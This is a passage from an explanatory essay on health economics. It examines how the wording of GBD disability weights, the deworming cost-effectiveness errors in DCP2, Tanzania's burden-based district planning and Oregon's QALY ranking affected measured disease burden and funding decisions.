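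The lay description of blindness mentioned worry and anxiety, great difficulty with some daily activities, and great difficulty leaving home without help. The description of complete deafness mentioned only that the person "cannot hear at all, even loud sounds", so respondents had to imagine how it would affect daily life.

The description of treated paraplegia also left out incontinence, an important problem that usually comes with the condition. The person described could not feel or move their legs and used a "lightweight and comfortable wheelchair".

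Mathers and Stevens listed some of the odd results. Urinary incontinence alone had a weight of 0.142, three times that of treated paraplegia. Complete deafness had a slightly lower weight than mild neck pain. Losing both arms, with treatment, had a weight of 0.044, while losing one arm had a weight of 0.130. The descriptions probably also explain this last result. The person with one arm needed help with lifting and cooking, but the person who had lost both had comfortable artificial arms and was "mostly independent".

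### Two explanations for the low weight for blindness

In 2013, soon after the weights came out, Hugh Taylor, Jost Jonas and others from the GBD's own expert group on vision loss argued in the *Lancet* that the weights for severe vision disorders were surprisingly low. They blamed descriptions that did not properly convey the consequences of losing one's sight. Taylor and Jonas had also co-written the paper that introduced the weights.

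Erik Nord objected that people do not think of a lasting disability as being ill. If he was right, asking people who is healthier will produce a low weight for blindness, however well the description is written.

If the problem is the descriptions, researchers can rewrite them and ask again, but if it is the question itself, they need to ask about something other than health.

For blindness, Nord's explanation seems stronger. The description already covered anxiety, daily activities and the difficulty of going out, and the weight still fell by two thirds. Adding more effects, such as losing a job, would have moved the description further from health and towards welfare. For deafness and paraplegia, poor wording was the more likely cause because the descriptions left out major effects of the condition, and the 2013 revision tested this.

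### Thirty rewritten descriptions

For the revision, Salomon and colleagues combined the 2010 comparisons with those from the European surveys, whose 30,660 respondents made up just over half of the total.

GBD 2013 needed weights for 235 health states, and the European surveys covered 183 of them. Of those 183, 135 kept their 2010 descriptions, 30 had rewritten descriptions, and 18 were new. For the rewritten states, the surveys included both the old and the new wording, but respondents never compared the two versions of the same state.

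The researchers added incontinence to the descriptions of all four spinal cord injuries. They revised the descriptions of the three most severe levels of hearing loss to include difficulty communicating and relating to other people, which they summed up as social isolation. They also made the descriptions of amputations and intellectual disability more consistent, and slightly changed others, including that of mild depression.

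The new respondents made little difference to most weights. Across 185 states with unchanged descriptions, the old and new weights had a correlation of 0.992, and 80% of the weights changed by less than a fifth. The weight for blindness, one of these states, fell by only 4%. But the weights for complete hearing loss and treated paraplegia, whose descriptions were reworded, rose by factors of 6.5 and 6.3. The change of respondents is very unlikely to have caused increases this large, which leaves the new wording as the main explanation.

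A programme's measured benefit changes by the same proportion as the weight. Suppose a vaccine prevents complete deafness in 100 people who would each have lived with it for 20 years. The vaccine averts 66 DALYs with the 2010 weight and 430 with the 2013 weight. A programme that looked too expensive in 2012 could have looked like good value three years later, even if it prevented the same amount of deafness.

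For paraplegia, the revision corrected a clear mistake. Incontinence is a bodily symptom, so it belongs in the weight even on a narrow definition of health. But the size of the increase is harder to explain. The GBD has a formula for people with two conditions, which multiplies together the share of full health that each condition leaves:

Combined weight = 1 − (1 − first weight) × (1 − second weight)

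With the 2010 weights for treated paraplegia and urinary incontinence, the formula gives 1 − 0.953 × 0.858, or about 0.18. The rewritten description produced a weight of 0.296. Respondents may have judged the two problems worse together than the formula assumes, or they may have imagined something more severe than the incontinence described on its own.

The change to the wording for deafness is more debatable, because isolation depends partly on other people. A deaf woman whose family and colleagues sign is less isolated than one whose neighbours avoid her, even if their hearing is identical. The 2010 researchers chose to measure health partly to keep such differences out of the weights. One defence of the new wording is that communication is a basic human function, and that the description of blindness already included worry and trouble going out. This is a reasonable argument for treating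 the two conditions alike, but it lets whoever writes the descriptions decide how much social disadvantage the weights include.

In a later experiment by King and colleagues, such details barely changed the average rating. This may still be consistent with the earlier results, because a small change on a rating scale can be a large proportional change in a disability weight near zero.

Salomon and colleagues concluded that changes in wording could matter more than differences between countries. In this revision, adding a symptom to a short description changed some weights far more than adding 30,660 European respondents changed most of the others.

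### The coffee experiment

The wording can also change a weight when the symptoms stay the same. Mathers and Stevens report that Joshua Salomon tested this in 2013 with a description of caffeine addiction. Each version described a person who takes something several times a day to stay alert and feels tired and irritable, and sometimes gets headaches, when the effects wear off. The versions differed in what the person was taking.

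| What the person takes | Disability weight |
|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.018 |
| Medication | 0.064 |
| An addictive substance | 0.067 |
| An addictive drug | 0.136 |
| An illegal, addictive drug | 0.198 |

The weight rose elevenfold from the first version to the last. Respondents may have disapproved of illegal drugs, which would bias a measure of health, or they may have sensibly guessed that an illegal drug does the person harm that the description left out.

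This mattered for real conditions because the GBD descriptions of drug dependence named the drugs. In 2010, heroin dependence had a weight of 0.641, higher than the weight for terminal cancer. When the description said "medication" instead of "heroin", the weight was 0.34. WHO adopted the lower figure. The GBD kept the drug names, partly because experts argued that the names gave respondents information about severity. In GBD 2013, moderate to severe dependence on heroin and other opioids had a weight of 0.697.

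### What the uncertainty intervals leave out

In 2010, the disability weight for complete hearing loss had an uncertainty interval of 0.020 to 0.052. The revised estimate, 0.215, was about four times the upper limit of that interval. The revised estimate for treated paraplegia was also about four times its old upper limit. The old and new intervals don't overlap for either condition.

The intervals come from bootstrapping. A computer draws answers at random from the survey data, using some more than once and leaving others out, until it has a new dataset of the same size. It then recalculates every weight. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times and reported the range of the middle 95% of results for each health state.

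The method shows how much a weight might have changed by chance if the researchers had asked another group of similar people the same questions. It cannot show how different descriptions would have changed the weight, because all 1,000 datasets contain answers to the same ones. In 2010, all the answers about complete deafness were based on a description that included being unable to hear loud sounds but did not mention trouble relating to others.

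The intervals also leave out uncertainty about what the weights should measure. For blindness, both the 1996 weight and WHO's weight lie above the GBD 2010 interval. The weights partly reflect different decisions about what to count, so the gap does not show that either of the higher weights is wrong. More respondents would narrow the interval but would not settle whether a weight should include the difficulty of finding work.

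Nor do the intervals fully cover uncertainty about the anchor, since only web volunteers had compared illness with death.

Even when the wording stayed the same, adding new respondents could move a weight outside its earlier interval. The weight for irregular heartbeat rose from 0.145 (interval 0.097 to 0.205) to 0.224. The new figure combined the 2010 answers with the European ones, so the Europeans must have judged the condition to be even more severe than 0.224 suggests. Such large changes were uncommon, but they show that the intervals do not reliably cover differences between populations.

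The 2010 interval for deafness was not wrong, because it applied to a state described in seven words and the 2013 weight applies to a different description. But analysts multiply the weight by the number of deaf people, not by the number of people who fit a survey description, and deaf people already had trouble communicating before the description changed.

Researchers could include some of this uncertainty by writing several reasonable descriptions of each state and reporting how much the weights differ. The European surveys had already tested two descriptions for each of 30 states. The ranges would be much wider for some conditions, but they would give a ministry a better idea of how far the next revision might move a weight.

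### WHO's separate weights

WHO set its own weights for vision loss, hearing loss, infertility, intellectual disability, dementia and several other conditions instead of waiting for new surveys. It published them in November 2013, as the European fieldwork ended, and kept the GBD 2010 values for most other health states.

To test Nord's suspicion, Mathers and Stevens first described all 220 health states using an extended version of the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, anxiety or depression, and cognition. Each area has three levels, from no problems to severe ones. They then marked 32 lasting conditions that respondents might not think of as ill health, including blindness, deafness, infertility and amputations with treatment.

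They used a regression to estimate how much each kind of problem adds to a disability weight, and to test whether the 32 marked conditions had lower weights than their problems implied. The weights were lower, by a wide and statistically significant margin. When Mathers and Stevens ran the same test on the weights used before 2010, they found no such difference.

They then fitted the formula to the other 188 states and used it to predict weights for the marked ones. The predicted weight for blindness was 0.338, about a third of the way from the GBD 2010 weight to the much higher 1996 one. The predicted weight for severe intellectual disability was 0.383, three times the GBD 2010 weight of 0.126.

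This is good evidence that the 2010 method treated these conditions differently, but it does not show why. Respondents might not have considered them ill health, or the descriptions might have left out some of the problems. WHO's profiles also included information that respondents never saw. For example, Mathers and Stevens added some effects on cognition to the profile for severe hearing loss after taking expert advice. Part of the gap between predicted and surveyed weights therefore comes from WHO's judgements about what deafness involves.

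For complete hearing loss, WHO's predicted weight of 0.281 falls inside the GBD 2013 interval, which came from the rewritten descriptions. This agreement gives some support to a weight well above 0.033. For treated paraplegia, the formula predicted 0.157, which is below the GBD 2013 interval, likely in part because the questionnaire has no separate item for incontinence. WHO did not adopt this prediction and kept the weight of 0.047.

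Neither set of weights is consistently higher. WHO's weight for blindness is about 1.8 times the GBD 2013 weight, but its weight for treated paraplegia is less than a sixth of the GBD's. Someone who picks a set because it gives one disability a higher weight may find that it gives another a very low one.

With the same estimates of how many people had each condition in 2011, WHO's changes to the weights raised the global YLD for vision loss from 16.0 million to 31.4 million and for hearing loss from 14.4 million to 25.6 million. The burden of infertility became 4.7 times as large.

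WHO called its 2013 estimates provisional and expected to revise some weights as new evidence arrived, so 0.338 is best cited as its 2013 figure for blindness. A 2017 WHO methods paper still lists the weights used in WHO's own estimates in a separate table from the GBD 2015 lay descriptions. IHME publishes the weights for the GBD, including those for GBD 2021. A planner who looks up the disability weight for a condition therefore needs to check which organisation produced it and in which year.

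### Ten deaths or a hundred cases of blindness

Suppose a ministry can afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. The first prevents ten deaths among people aged 30 to 34. Each of these deaths counts as 54 lost years of life under the GBD 2010 life table, so the programme averts 540 DALYs. The second prevents 100 cases of blindness that would each have lasted 20 years. The DALYs it averts equal those 2,000 years of blindness multiplied by the disability weight.

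| Source of the weight | Weight for blindness | DALYs averted by preventing blindness | Programme that averts more DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 revision | 0.60 | 1,200 | Preventing blindness |
| GBD 2010 | 0.195 | 390 | Preventing deaths |
| WHO, 2013 | 0.338 | 676 | Preventing blindness |
| GBD 2013 | 0.187 | 374 | Preventing deaths |

The better programme changes twice between the 1996 weight and WHO's, and again if the ministry moves to GBD 2013. The numbers of deaths and cases of blindness prevented are the same in every row. WHO also used a longer reference lifespan, which puts the loss from ten deaths at this age at 596 years of life, but preventing blindness is still the better programme under WHO's weight.

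The two programmes avert the same number of DALYs at a blindness weight of 0.27, since 2,000 × 0.27 = 540. A careful analyst might try every weight in the GBD 2013 interval, from 0.124 to 0.260, and find that preventing blindness averts between 248 and 520 DALYs, always fewer than the 540 averted by preventing the deaths. The analyst could then report that the ranking was robust to uncertainty in the disability weight, even though using WHO's weight would reverse it.

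## Worm infections: a low weight, a faulty estimate and the money for treatment

A change of 0.01 in the disability weight makes little difference to the burden of blindness, but it can nearly double the burden of a mild infection that affects more than a hundred million people.

One example is schistosomiasis, which people catch from fresh water where snails have released the larvae of parasitic worms called blood flukes. The worms' eggs lodge in the body and inflame the tissue around them, sometimes for decades. A minority of patients develop serious damage to the liver, bladder or kidneys, while many others are tired, anaemic or in pain. GBD 2021 estimated 151.4 million cases, 12,858 deaths and 1.75 million DALYs for 2021 (Shen and Luo, 2025, *The impact of schistosomiasis on the Global Disease Burden*). Raising the average weight per case by 0.01 would add 1.51 million DALYs to that total.

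The table shows the years lived with disability (YLD) for three average weights from the dispute over this disease. The last two columns use the ends of the GBD's uncertainty interval for the number of cases.

| Average weight | Years of infection equal to one lost year of life | YLD, 151.4 million cases | YLD, 109.1 million cases | YLD, 198.7 million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.8 million | 0.5 million | 1.0 million |
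| 0.02 | 50 | 3.0 million | 2.2 million | 4.0 million |
| 0.15 | 7 | 22.7 million | 16.4 million | 29.8 million |

The choice of weight changes the burden by a factor of 30, compared with a factor of 1.8 for uncertainty about the number of cases.

Official estimates of the combined burden of schistosomiasis and intestinal worms have varied widely, partly because of small adjustments to the weights. The estimate was almost 18 million DALYs for 1990 and 4.7 million for 2001, and at one point in between it was 2.6 million. At the highest figure, worms ranked close to malaria and tuberculosis, and at the lowest they ranked with gonorrhoea and ear infections.

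### The dispute over 0.005

The GBD originally gave schistosomiasis a weight of 0.005 in children and 0.006 in people aged 15 or over, regardless of the species of worm or how heavy the infection was. In 2005 Charles King, a specialist in tropical disease, and two colleagues challenged these weights. They screened 482 reports from 1921 to 2002 and used 135 of them. Infected people had more anaemia, chronic pain, diarrhoea and undernutrition, and they tolerated exercise less well. King's team put the disability at between 2% and 15%, depending on which aspect of functioning they looked at.

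This is good evidence that the infection does more harm than a weight of 0.005 suggests, but it does not establish a new weight. Someone who has lost 10% of their stamina has not necessarily lost a tenth of what they would lose by dying, and no one in the studies was asked to make that comparison. King's team said the estimate should be confirmed by surveys of patients' preferences.

Other researchers soon reached even higher numbers. Finkelstein, Schleinitz and colleagues (2008), in *Decision-Model Estimation of the Age-Specific Disability Weight for Schistosomiasis Japonica*, estimated how likely an infected person was to develop each complication and applied a weight to each one. They took the weights for diarrhoea, anaemia, epilepsy and cognitive impairment from the GBD. Their overall estimates were 0.098 for children and 0.186 for adults. A 2007 study of patients in China, based on a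 quality-of-life questionnaire, had found an average of 0.191. King (2008), in *Schistosomiasis Japonica*, took the agreement between two different methods as a reason for confidence in the results.

However, both studies concerned *Schistosoma japonicum*, an Asian species that lays more eggs and causes more inflammation than the others. It accounted for only about 1 million of the estimated 187 million infections at the time. The two studies are therefore a poor guide to the right weight for Africa, where nearly all infected people live and other species cause the infections.

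Finkelstein and colleagues borrowed many of their weights from the GBD, so much of the gap between 0.005 and their results must come from differences in which complications are counted as part of the disease. King and Bertino (2008) made the GBD's omission of complications one of their main complaints in *Asymmetries of Poverty*. The GBD treats anaemia as a separate condition. To avoid counting the same loss twice, it excluded much of the anaemia and undernutrition caused by worms from the worm weights.

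The world's total burden can still be correct under this arrangement, as long as the anaemia is counted somewhere. But an analyst who evaluates a worm treatment using only the disability weight for worm infection will leave out the anaemia that the treatment prevents. King and Bertino were right that a system designed to add up a total can produce the wrong result for a programme.

King and Bertino also argued more broadly that the method undervalues the diseases of the poor because it uses one average weight everywhere. Losing a little strength harms a subsistence farmer more than an office worker, and a person with one kind of worm often has several. They wanted weights that reflected local poverty. This would make the weights a measure of welfare, whereas the GBD soon moved away from measuring welfare.

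### Asking people who have worms

King and Bertino also doubted that the panels behind the GBD weights understood life with a chronic infection, and they preferred surveys of patients. Fürst, Silué and colleagues (2012) carried out such a survey in rural Côte d'Ivoire for *Schistosomiasis, Soil-Transmitted Helminthiasis, and Sociodemographic Factors Influence Quality of Life of Adults*. They tested 187 adults for parasites and asked them about their physical, psychological and social well-being and their surroundings. After adjustment for wealth and other factors, adults infected with *Schistosoma mansoni*, a common African species, scored 16 points lower for quality of life on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers suggested treating this as a disability of 16%.

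Only four people, or 2.1% of the sample, had the infection, which is too few to support a weight for 150 million people, regardless of statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 29 points, and the difference was not statistically significant without the adjustments.

The survey also linked whipworm, an intestinal parasite, to a quality-of-life score 13 points lower, but the published averages are inconsistent with each other. They are 75.8 for uninfected people, 63.6 for infected people and 63.9 for the whole group. Only five of the 187 people had whipworm, so the whole group's average should be above 75. Swapping the infected and uninfected labels makes the arithmetic work, but it would mean that infected people had the better quality of life.

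*Effect of Schistosomiasis and Soil-Transmitted Helminth Infections on Physical Fitness*, a study of schoolchildren in the same country, concluded that its results might support the tiny GBD weights, at least for children, who rarely have advanced disease. It added that untreated infections can cause lasting illness later in life. A child's current fitness therefore does not fully measure the value of treatment.

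Surveys of infected people may also understate the harm. Osakunor, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Unravelling the true biopsychosocial impact of schistosomiasis*, describe a study in which 42% of participants reported full health, although about two thirds had parasites and symptoms. People who have had worms since childhood may never have known good health, and so may consider feeling unwell normal. This makes their low ratings of the harm harder to trust than those of patients with paraplegia, who remember life before the injury. Osakunor and colleagues suggest questioning people before and after treatment, so that they can compare how they feel.

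The evidence is much clearer for advanced disease, with estimated weights of 0.20 to 0.44 for severe complications in Uganda. Osakunor and colleagues call the findings inconclusive for mild infections in sub-Saharan Africa, which affect the total most.

### The GBD team's replies and the present weight

Mathers, Ezzati and Lopez (2007), who were among the GBD's makers, had given its critics a general answer in *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases*. They thought that uncertainty about basic facts, such as how many people have a disease, probably mattered far more for setting priorities than severity scores or age weights. The figures above suggest otherwise for the number of people with schistosomiasis, but the argument is stronger for deaths. *Persistent Burden of Schistosomiasis in South Africa* cites an estimate of 280,000 deaths a year, about 22 times the GBD figure. If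 that is correct, the deaths missing from the GBD figure would add several million DALYs, whatever the disability weight.

Another reply, from reviewers who re-examined schistosomiasis at WHO's request, was that a higher weight would hardly change the ranking of diseases. Critics of King's approach added that the same method would also raise the weights of other neglected diseases. King answered that many decisions depend on the cost per DALY averted, so the size of the weight matters as well as the rank.

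King's answer is correct if a ministry judges programmes against a fixed threshold, since a higher weight lowers the cost per DALY averted. But if the weights of all illnesses rose together, existing health services would also be averting DALYs more cheaply than estimated, so the threshold should fall. The main lasting effect would be to favour treating illness over preventing deaths.

The 2010 revision dealt with part of the criticism by adding separate states for diarrhoea, painful urination, anaemia and advanced liver disease. King (2015), in *It's Time to Dispel the Myth of "Asymptomatic" Schistosomiasis*, objected that the revision still gave most infected people almost no weight and left out infertility, stunted growth and advanced disease of the urinary and genital organs.

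King traced the idea that the infection could be harmless to surveys from the 1970s, which found that people with few eggs in their stool or urine were no sicker than neighbours with none. A single test misses many infections, and King thought that at least 20% to 40% of the supposedly uninfected neighbours had worms too. These missed infections would hide a real difference between the groups, but they do not prove King's stronger claim that everyone with the infection is ill to some extent. Trials that left some people untreated could help to settle the question, but King thought they would probably now be considered unethical, given the known risks.

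The average weight implied by the GBD 2021 totals is still low. Even if all 1.75 million DALYs came from illness, the average per case would be less than 0.012. Deaths probably account for about half a million of the DALYs, which leaves an average of roughly 0.008, somewhat higher than the original weight but less than half the lowest figure King's team proposed.

### A treatment that seemed to cost $3.41 per DALY

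In 2006, the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2) presented worm treatment as one of the most cost-effective health measures in the world, even though the low disability weights for worm infections should make treating them look expensive. DCP2, a joint project of the World Bank, WHO, the US National Institutes of Health and the Population Reference Bureau, was one of the most widely used guides to health spending. It estimated that treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY averted. Only hygiene promotion cost less per DALY, and family planning cost 34 times as much as deworming.

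GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had used the figure. Its staff became suspicious because the number did not fit what they knew about the treatment and another study had put the cost at $280. They corresponded with six scholars for months before obtaining the original spreadsheet. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) set out five mistakes, and the scholars confirmed the major ones. Correcting all five raised the cost from $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY.

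Nearly all of the benefit in the spreadsheet came from preventing the lasting cognitive impairment that roundworm can cause. According to the spreadsheet, 22% of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had this impairment, with a disability weight of 0.463. GiveWell multiplied these figures by the region's 110 million children of that age and got 11.2 million DALYs a year. The GBD's own estimate of the burden of roundworm in the same children was 31,000.

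| Mistake | Type | In the spreadsheet | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped weights for roundworm | Weight | 0.463 for cognitive impairment | 0.024 |
| Swapped weights for whipworm | Weight | 0.116–0.138 for cognitive impairment, 0.024 for severe dysentery | The other way round |
| Children at risk counted as cases | Calculation | Every child at risk of impairment has it | 5% of them have it |
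| Wrong population | Calculation | Cases among a million children assigned to 208,530 children | Cases among a million children |
| Wrong duration | Calculation | Severe dysentery from whipworm lasts 0.05 years | One year |

The roundworm mistake began in the GBD's published tables, which swapped the weights for cognitive impairment and a blocked intestine. The impairment was a loss of 5 to 10 IQ points, but its printed weight of 0.463 was 19 times the correct one and not far below the 0.60 for blindness. Colin Mathers of WHO confirmed the swap to GiveWell. WHO had already corrected its own spreadsheets, but a 2007 paper by Mathers and colleagues still printed the wrong weight.

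The estimate counted children at risk as cases and used the wrong population. Together, these errors exaggerated the number of impaired children about a hundredfold. The correct share of children who were impaired in Latin America was about 0.23%.

GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* gives the cost at different stages of the correction, so readers can compare the two types of mistake.

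| Corrections | Cost per DALY averted |
|---|---|
| None | $3.41 |
| Roundworm weight only | $23.92 |
| Number of cases and whipworm weights, but not the roundworm weight | $256 |
| Number of cases and both sets of weights | $529 |
| All five | $326 |

Correcting the roundworm weight first multiplies the estimated cost by seven, but correcting it after the number of cases has been corrected only doubles the cost, because cognitive impairment then accounts for a much smaller part of the benefit. The effect of a wrong weight therefore depends on the other errors in the estimate. Here the calculation mistakes distorted the result more, although the weight alone was enough to make a moderately good programme look outstanding. The last correction made deworming look better, because a treatment does more good if the dysentery it prevents would have lasted a year.

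DCP2 also misprinted the cost of treating schistosomiasis. Its chapter on worms gave $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY, when the correct range was $336 to $692.

GiveWell thought the corrected figures overstated the cost of treatment. DCP2 had counted only a year of benefit, and allowing for lifelong impairment brought the cost of treating intestinal worms down to $138 per DALY. For schistosomiasis, a GiveWell volunteer, Jonah Sinick, estimated $28 to $70. This was far below $336 mainly because he used a disability weight of 0.02 to 0.05, following researchers who wanted a higher weight than DCP2's 0.005 to 0.006. The World Bank had initially described anything below about $100 per DALY as highly cost-effective, so the disputed weight determined whether schistosomiasis treatment qualified.

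### Why the mistakes lasted five years

The chapter had 18 authors, including leading experts on intestinal worms. GiveWell argued that any such expert would have noticed the problem if they had seen that almost all the benefit came from one rare symptom. But the book printed only the result, and hardly anyone can tell whether a cost per DALY is reasonable just by looking at it. A donor who relies on a faulty figure may never find out, because nobody observes how many DALYs the money averted.

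A list of the symptoms that contributed most to the total would have quickly revealed that someone had put the numbers in the wrong rows, but an uncertainty interval around the weight would not have.

GiveWell chose the deworming figure partly because it looked too good, and extreme results are more likely than ordinary ones to contain large mistakes. This case therefore does not show that other estimates in DCP2 were wrong by a factor of 100. Still, the weight had been wrong in print since 1996, and specialists on the disease had used it without noticing the error.

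### What is known about the effect on funding

Many organisations cited DCP2's figures to argue for more deworming. GiveWell lists an article in the *Lancet*, a report by a coalition against child hunger, and an editorial by Peter Hotez, the DCP2 chapter's lead author. Hotez had co-founded a network on neglected tropical diseases that received more than $40 million from the Gates Foundation. The foundation paid for most of DCP2 and gave another $4.4 million to publicise its findings. Several groups that advise donors, including GiveWell, also used the estimates.

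This shows that the figures were part of the case for funding, but not how much donors gave because of them. The Gates Foundation may have supported Hotez's network for other reasons, such as the number of people infected or the low price of the drugs. To measure the effect of the $3.41 estimate, researchers would need records of how donors made their decisions, or a change in grants after the correction that nothing else explained. GiveWell's article provides neither. Giving What We Can, which also advises donors, responded in *Neglected tropical diseases* by reviewing its deworming pages and discussing the mistakes.

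The claim that low weights have kept money away from worm diseases is also an inference. King and Bertino wrote that many policy-makers and funders use DALYs as their only measure of a disease's impact, and that wrong estimates would "undoubtedly" lead to wrong decisions. They did not trace any decision to a weight, and they described the effect on priorities as a conjecture. *Persistent Burden of Schistosomiasis in South Africa* cites WHO figures showing that only 75.3 million of the 251.4 million people who needed preventive drugs received them. But Osakunor and colleagues point to incomplete coverage and a shortage of the drug, so the weight alone cannot explain the shortfall.

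If funders had followed DALYs closely, the low weight for schistosomiasis would have reduced spending on worm treatment, while the $3.41 estimate would have increased it. Many programmes treat both kinds of infection at once, so the two effects would often have applied to the same programmes.

### From DALYs to income

GiveWell still considered deworming promising after the correction, but its reasons had little to do with the symptoms in the spreadsheet. In January 2013 GiveWell (2013) published a blog post by someone who had worked through its calculations and realised that the recommendation depended on child development. If children without worms develop better, they should earn more as adults. The post therefore compared the extra income from deworming with the extra income from giving poor families cash, and deworming was not clearly better.

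The evidence came largely from Kenya, where the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied a school deworming programme. *Economic evaluations of human schistosomiasis interventions*, a systematic review, reports their estimate that treatment would raise the present value of a child's future wages by more than $30. Treatment cost less than a dollar per child. The $30 was a forecast based on better school attendance and the usual effect of schooling on pay. Later research followed the children into adulthood and measured their earnings.

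This argument doesn't use the disability weight, but its result is sensitive to other numbers. The Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effect on well-being, examined GiveWell's model in *Deworming and decay*. The model assumed that the gain in income lasted 40 years without shrinking, but the institute found that the gain declined over time in the main study GiveWell relied on. If a gain shrinks by 10% a year, for example, its total over 40 years is about ten times the first year's gain, compared with 40 times if it never shrinks. The institute also objected in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* that the analysis relied on a single long-term study.

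Measuring the benefit of deworming as extra income makes it easy to compare with cash transfers, but harder to compare with malaria nets that save children's lives. A donor choosing between deworming and nets needs to know how much extra income is worth as much as a life, and disability weights do not cover income. GiveWell sets that rate with its own moral weights.

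## Public budgets and the law: Tanzania, Oregon and the US limits on QALYs

Whether DALYs changed what donors spent on worms is mostly guesswork, but the records are clearer for two public budgets. In the late 1990s, two districts in Tanzania used burden figures to plan their health spending. In 1990, Oregon ranked medical treatments by formula to decide which to pay for. Oregon used quality weights of the kind found in a QALY rather than GBD disability weights, but both convert illness into years of life.

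### Two districts in Tanzania

In 1993, the World Bank advised spending small health budgets on cost-effective services aimed at the largest disease burdens. Tanzania's Ministry of Health and Canada's International Development Research Centre tested this advice in Rufiji and Morogoro, two rural districts with about 741,000 people. *Fixing Health Systems*, a book by de Savigny, Kasale and other staff of the Tanzania Essential Health Interventions Project (TEHIP), describes the project.

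The planners first had to find out what people were dying of. Clinic records were little help because almost 80% of deaths happened at home, so fieldworkers visited every household in a sample area every four months. After a death, a trained interviewer asked the family about the symptoms, and three doctors assigned a cause. Each year the project gave district managers a chart showing how much of the burden each health service could address, and software that showed how they had divided their budget.

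TEHIP reported that malaria caused 30% of the years of life lost but received 5% of the budget. Malaria's share of the budget later rose to 25%. Districts without the charts kept their old spending pattern. In 30 district plans from 2002, the main childhood illnesses caused 37% of the disease burden but received 17% of the money. The largest share, sometimes more than half, went to a long list of minor problems that together caused less than 15% of the burden.

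Disability weights played no part in this shift. De Savigny reports in *Choosing health interventions and setting priorities* that the charts counted only years of life lost to early death, with the age weights and discount then standard in DALYs. When the team also modelled years lived with disability, neither the shape of the chart nor the order of the services changed. The value choices that could have affected spending were the age weights and discount, which made an infant's death count for much less. Childhood illness still came near the top, so dropping the age weights and discount would only have strengthened the case for spending more on it.

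The weights made no difference partly because malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea were killing so many children. The chart also had only a handful of broad categories, and doubling a small one would not have moved it above malaria. In a country with fewer early deaths, or in a choice between two mild diseases, the weights could easily matter. Even in these districts, a count of deaths left out some of what people wanted. When the project asked villagers about their priorities, some mentioned dental care and first aid for skin conditions, which rarely prevent deaths.

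### What the fall in child deaths can be credited to

In Morogoro, annual deaths among children under five fell from about 35 to about 20 per 1,000 between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, a drop of more than 40%. De Savigny's paper reports a smaller fall of 18.8% from 1999 to 2002, and a 31.2% fall in infant mortality. Over the same three years, death rates elsewhere in Tanzania were flat or rising slowly.

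That comparison is encouraging, but the districts received much more than charts. The project added an average of $0.92 per person a year over its first four years, in a country that had been spending $6 to $8. The districts used the money to retrain health workers, repair clinics, and buy radios, motorcycles and a fast boat for the Rufiji delta. They promoted bed nets against malaria, and the ministry was changing the country's malaria drugs. Nurses and clinical officers also adopted a new routine of checking sick children for several illnesses at once. De Savigny and colleagues credit this routine with an important share of the fall in deaths, and write that nothing would have changed without the extra money.

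Any of these improvements could have saved children even if nobody had measured the burden of disease. Separating the effects would have required giving some districts the money without the charts and others the charts without the money. Child deaths later fell across the country too. *Factors associated with the decline in under-five diarrhea mortality in Tanzania* (2019) gives a decline from 161 to 54 deaths per 1,000 live births between 1990 and 2015. The project's results are good evidence that a better-run and slightly richer health system saves lives, but weaker evidence that matching spending to the burden of disease does.

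The project had also planned to give planners a tool for comparing cost-effectiveness, but the districts could not use one because they did not know how many people most services reached. They ended up spending roughly in proportion to burden, which can differ a lot from buying the most health for the money. A rule reduced this problem by restricting the extra funds to services already known to be cost-effective.

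The districts' first obstacle was a lack of people who could draw up contracts, order supplies and issue cheques. The project offered each district up to $2 per person a year, but in the first year they managed to spend only $0.57.

### Oregon's formula

Oregon's experiment grew out of the state legislature's decision in 1987 to stop paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which the state and federal governments fund together. Later that year a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, Coby Howard, needed a bone marrow transplant and died amid heavy publicity. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, responded by seeking to insure everyone below the poverty line and to pay for it by covering fewer treatments, dropping the least useful first (Bodenheimer 1997, *The Oregon Health Plan*).

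A 1989 law set up a commission of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumers to rank the treatments. The legislature would draw a line across the list and pay for everything above it. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) evaluated the method in 1992. Paul Terdal, a campaigner against QALYs, later sent that evaluation to Oregon's legislators with a letter, *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024).

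The commission's first list, in May 1990, ranked each pair of a condition and a treatment by a single number:

Score = cost ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

A low score meant a high rank. The net benefit was the average improvement in quality of life on the QALY scale, so the score was a cost per QALY.

The quality weights came from a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians in early 1990. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the OTA evaluation, reports that respondents rated 29 symptoms and limitations from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. They had to imagine that each problem was permanent and their only one. The commission used the average drop in rating as the weight.

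| Symptom or limitation | Loss of quality |
|---|---|
| Wearing glasses or contact lenses | 0.055 |
| Needing help to eat or go to the bathroom | 0.106 |
| Being overweight or having acne on the face | 0.215 |
| Often being depressed or upset | 0.326 |
| Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea | 0.370 |
| A bad burn over large areas of the body | 0.372 |
| Using a walker or a wheelchair under one's own control | 0.373 |
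| Being in bed, or in a wheelchair someone else controls | 0.560 |

Acne looks twice as bad as needing help to use the toilet because the survey measured the two differently. Respondents rated acne by itself but rated the need for help as part of a set of limitations, and the researchers then worked out how much it added to the rest. The weight for diarrhoea is high partly because respondents were imagining a lifetime of it.

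Oregon had adapted its questions from an earlier survey in San Diego, where people gave ratings in person. In the San Diego survey, being in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controls lowered the score by 0.077, about a seventh of the Oregon figure. More than a third of the Oregon responses were inconsistent.

### From a rating to a cost per QALY

Doctors and other practitioners estimated what would happen to patients with and without each treatment. OTA worked through the example of surgery for chronic ear infection.

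| Outcome after five years | Quality of life | Without surgery | With surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 15% | 1% |
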